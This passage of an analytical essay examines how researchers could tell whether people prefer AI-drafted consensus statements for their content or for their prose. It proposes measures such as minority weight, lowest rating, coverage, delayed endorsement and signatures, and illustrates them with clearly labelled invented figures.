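where $a$ and $d$ are the embeddings of the agreeing and disagreeing sentences. Anything in the text that doesn't bear on this line drops out of the calculation. Polish should therefore affect the result much less than it affects a reader, though it would be worth checking this with plain and polished versions of the same statement.

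To find out how much influence the minority had, the researchers modelled each group statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions. They treated the members on the less popular side of the question as the minority and added up their weights. In rough terms,

$$\text{statement} = (1 - w)\times\text{majority} + w\times\text{minority}$$

The minority's weight $w$ was 0.29 in the machine's first statements, the same as the minority's average share, and 0.36 (standard error 0.03) after critiques. With hypothetical average positions of 0.8 on the line for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, the first statement would be at about 0.63 and the revised one at about 0.58.

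These average weights could hide groups in which the machine ignored the minority and others in which it gave the minority too much weight. The positions are also imprecise. For individual opinions, they correlated at 0.64 with people's direct ratings of their own positions, so they account for only about 41% of the variation in those ratings.

A bigger problem is that a vague statement can look generous to the minority. "Speed limits should keep everyone safe while respecting the needs of drivers" favors neither side, so it might be placed at 0.5. With the invented positions above, that would give the minority a weight of 0.5, although they gain nothing from the statement. A compromise that nobody had suggested may not fit on the line. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that the measure is imperfect, because common ground often involves new ways of framing the issue, beyond averaging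 the initial opinions.

The article gives no such weights for the mediators' statements. Others may be able to calculate them from the evaluation data, which Tessler and colleagues have made public, but the estimates would be rough. In the main experiments, 77% of rounds began with some disagreement. If the same was true with human mediators, about 230 of their statements would be usable. Assuming that standard errors scale with sample size in the usual way and that the two sets of statements are independent, an analysis of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in minority weight of about 0.22. It would probably show if mediators almost ignored minorities, but not if they gave them slightly too little weight.

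### Changes in members' views

If a statement finds common ground, members might move closer together after reading it. In the 2024 study, group agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of members on each side, rose by about eight points. Between the start and end of the session, it rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in three sets of participants. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When one member of a group of five switches from the minority to the majority, the group's agreement rises by 40 points, so a rise of about eight points is equivalent to one such switch for every five times a group discussed a question.

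The 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge (−0.5 points, standard error 1). They also skipped the critique stage, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reading a group statement from the effect of critiquing it.

The experiment with human mediators had no critique stage, yet the exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds that the human mediator's statement won. This is some evidence that the critiques were not essential to convergence. But those groups had also read the machine's statement, so a new experiment should show each group statements from only one kind of writer. Hale and Gratch did the equivalent in their study of disputes, where no participant had both an AI mediator and a human one.

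Members might also move because the statement is persuasive, whether or not it represents them. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested whether AI chatbots could bring Americans' views on the war in Ukraine and immigration policy closer together. In the first of two randomised experiments, the AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. This figure can't be compared directly with the eight points from the 2024 study, because the measures and participants were different. But the experiment shows that an AI can bring people's views together through persuasion, without drafting a statement on a group's behalf.

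Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine had pushed people towards the majority by repeatedly showing them statements on the majority's side. If it had, groups that saw more of these statements should have moved further towards the majority, but the researchers found no such relationship (coefficient 0.058, standard error 0.07). This makes it less likely that exposure to the majority's position explains the movement. Persuasive prose could still have drawn people towards a well-written compromise, which this analysis would not have detected.

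The survey at the end of each round gives another reason to suspect that the writing mattered. In 66.6% of cases, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in only 30.1% of cases. So in at least 36% of cases, people preferred the machine's wording to their own without reporting a move towards the group. The statement may have included a reason they had forgotten to mention, or they may have just liked it better than a paragraph they had written in five minutes.

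Researchers could also swap statements, showing some groups their own and others an equally polished one from a group with different opinions. If members moved as far towards another group's statement as others did towards their own, persuasion would be the likelier explanation. If members moved only towards their own group's statement, its fit with the group would matter more.

### The least satisfied member

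Average endorsement can rise because people who already agreed now agree more strongly. For a group that needs everyone's consent, the lowest rating may matter more. In this invented example, five members rate two statements:

| | Ratings | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator's statement | 7, 6, 6, 5, 2 | 5.2 | 2 |
| AI's statement | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 | 5.4 | 4 |

The average ratings are close, but the lowest rating is much higher for the AI's statement. Better prose would tend to raise everyone's rating by a similar amount, whereas a concession to a dissenter should raise the lowest rating more than it raises the average. However, members who already give a 7 can't go higher, so better prose may also raise mainly the low ratings. A vague statement can also raise the lowest rating by giving the dissenter nothing to object to.

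Bakker and colleagues compared versions of their model by each group's lowest rating and by its average rating. The full system beat the simpler versions on both measures, even though it chose among drafts by predicted average approval. This suggests that its advantage didn't come only from pleasing people who were easy to please. The 2024 article doesn't report a similar comparison with the mediators.

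The lowest of five ratings is also a noisy measure, because one careless answer can determine it, and it depends on group size. If ratings follow a bell curve, the lowest of five averages about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of three about 0.85. Researchers should therefore compare the two writers within the same groups and exclude any member who rated only one of the statements.

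### Coverage of each member's points

Coverage is the share of each member's positions and reasons that a statement includes. If a delivery driver says that slower roads mean longer shifts and that drivers get no extra pay for them, a statement that mentions only the longer shifts covers half of the driver's points. Outside readers can list each member's points before seeing either statement, then mark which ones each statement reports correctly. Counting by member prevents a statement from scoring well just by reporting everything the most talkative member wrote.

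If content explains the AI's lead, its statements should include more of what members said, and the members whose points only the AI included should be the ones who prefer its statement. If both statements include the same points and members still endorse the AI's more strongly, the reason may be its prose or a better proposal for reconciling those points. Including every point also isn't enough to make a good consensus statement, because a statement can list them all without stating anything the group agrees on.

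*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a way to automate part of this. It groups similar contributions into clusters and scores a statement by how closely its clauses match each one:

$$\text{coverage}(s) = \sum_k w_k \max_{c \in s}\, \text{sim}(c, C_k)$$

Here $c$ is a clause of the statement $s$, $C_k$ is a cluster of contributions with weight $w_k$, and sim is the similarity of their embeddings. The paper suggests flagging any cluster whose best match is below 0.7. In its invented example, a statement on transport policy mentions "inclusive design" but not the wheelchair-accessible vehicles that one cluster of participants wanted, and that cluster's best match is 0.52.

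The proposal is untested, and similarity may be too crude a measure for consensus statements. A program may score "We should lower the speed limit" and "We should not lower the speed limit" as similar because they share nearly all their words, although they commit the group to opposite things. The paper itself recommends that people, not language models, judge whether a statement represents participants fairly.

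It also proposes removing a contribution and having the model write the statement again to see what changes. This tests for exclusion in the text instead of the ratings. Because a model's wording varies from one run to the next, researchers would need several drafts with the contribution and several without it. To run the same test on human-written statements, they would need different mediators for the two conditions, since someone who has read an opinion can't reliably write as if they hadn't.

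*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measures coverage person by person, but only for AI-written summaries. The researchers trained a program on people's ratings to predict how well a summary represents a given opinion, then applied it to summaries of 1,000 opinions. On tariff policy, opinions from people who considered themselves in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower than other opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. On a question about how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. One point on the five-point scale people had used equals 0.125 on this scale, so a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 points. When the researchers split the opinions at random, the difference was at most 0.002, so the gap was not caused by one group being smaller.

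These figures are predictions, and the program's scores for individual ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48. A human mediator faced with a thousand opinions might leave out far more.

### Asking again later, and asking for a signature

People can endorse a statement in the moment and change their minds later. A month after the session, researchers could send members both statements again, still without saying who wrote them, and ask how far they agree with each. The AI's lead should shrink more if it came mainly from a good first impression than if it came from the content. Walter's result is a reason for caution, because persuasion can evidently last a month too. Some members won't reply, and those who do may be more satisfied than the rest, but this distorts the comparison less if every member who replies rates both statements.

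In the 2024 experiment, members gave their final positions in the same session, which lasted about an hour. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues called it an open empirical question whether people who never meet will accept and carry out a proposal in the long term. No published study seems to have compared AI-written and human-written consensus statements after a delay.

None of the studies seems to have asked members to sign the statements. A study could let members sign either statement, both or neither, and then send the signed statements to the local council. If members liked the AI's statement mainly for its style, its lead over the human-written one should be smaller in signatures than in ratings.

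Signatures also depend on things other than agreement, since some people dislike signing anything and others don't care enough about speed limits to bother. This should affect both writers' statements about equally, but fewer people would sign, making a difference harder to detect. If 30% of members would sign the mediators' statements and 36% the AI's (invented figures), a study would need about 960 independent answers for each writer. Researchers could raise the stakes without asking for names by having groups decide how to spend a small sum of real money and making the statement binding if enough members accept it.

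### Whether endorsement is the right target

All of these measures assume that a good statement is one members endorse for the right reasons. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that this is the wrong aim for democratic deliberation. In his view, Google's system derives its legitimacy only from its output, and its design doesn't allow a discussion to end with people recognizing that their positions are irreconcilable. He points out that Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. For Habermas, people must exchange arguments and be open to agreement, but they may not reach it.

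Palomo Hernández also objects that participants only write opinions and rate statements on their own, and never have to defend a view to someone who disagrees. He argues that deliberation should help people work out what they ought to want, while the machine searches for the text that best satisfies what they already want.

Tessler and colleagues address a similar worry in their 2024 article. They reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. It can describe a range of opinions, and members may endorse it as a kind of "settled disagreement" reached through a fair process. They accept that people may still disagree afterwards, and say that any real use of the machine should be part of a larger deliberative process.

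This answers the claim that the system has no room for disagreement, because a group can endorse an accurate record of its differences and members can give every statement a low rating. But it doesn't answer the criticism of the process, because ratings of a finished text can't show whether members had to justify their views to each other. That criticism applies equally to the human mediators in the 2024 experiment, who also wrote from private opinions. It therefore limits what either the mediators or the machine could achieve by winning the comparison, but it isn't a reason to prefer the mediators.

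Endorsement ratings are hard to interpret if some members endorse a statement because they agree with it and others because it seems a fair record of the group's views. Researchers could ask members which reason they had. They could also offer a third text, alongside the AI's and the mediator's statements, that says only that the group has not agreed. If members often chose the third text, comparing only the other two would hide the group's preference for it.

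### Reading the measures together

No single measure rules out every other explanation, so the pattern across them matters more than any one result.

| Measure | If content explains the AI's lead | If style explains the AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion test | Endorsement drops more for the AI than for the mediators when the writer hasn't seen a member's opinion | The drop is about the same for both |
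| Swap | The lead shrinks or disappears in another group | The lead is about as large in another group |
| Minority weight | The AI's weight is closer to the minority's share | The weights are about equal |
| Changes of view | Members move mainly towards their own group's statement | They move as far towards another group's polished statement |
| Lowest rating | The lead is larger for the least satisfied member than on average | The lead is about the same for everyone |
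| Coverage | The AI includes more of what members said | Coverage is about equal |
| Endorsement after a month | Most of the lead remains | The lead fades |
| Signatures | The lead carries over | The lead is small or absent |

Suppose a new experiment produces these results, all of them invented:

| | AI | Mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement by the statement's own group | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Endorsement by another group | 4.9 | 4.7 |
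| Drop when the writer hasn't seen a member's opinion | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Minority weight, with a minority share of 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Rise in group agreement, in groups with only one writer | 8 points | 8 points |
| Average lowest rating | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Share of members' points included | 61% | 60% |
| Endorsement after a month | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Members who sign | 34% | 33% |

Members rate the AI's statements 0.3 points higher than the mediators' in the groups the AI wrote for and 0.2 points higher in groups it knew nothing about, so only about a third of its lead depends on writing for a particular group. The AI and the mediators represent members about equally well on the exclusion test, the minority weights and the coverage figures. The least satisfied member's rating is also 0.3 points higher for the AI's statements, as one would expect if better prose had raised everyone's rating. After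 a month most of the lead is gone, and members are hardly more willing to sign the AI's statements than the mediators'.

Most of this lead therefore looks like a preference for the AI's writing. The main alternative is that the AI proposed more moderate policies, which would also appeal to strangers. Researchers could test this by polishing the mediators' statements without changing what they propose and having other groups rate them again. If the statements' average rating rose from 4.7 to 4.9, better writing would be enough to explain the lead among strangers.

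Different results on two measures would change this reading considerably. If other groups rated both writers' statements 4.7, the AI's whole lead would depend on how well its statements fitted the groups they were written for. If 41% of members also signed the AI's statements and 33% signed the mediators', it would be hard to argue that people just liked the prose.
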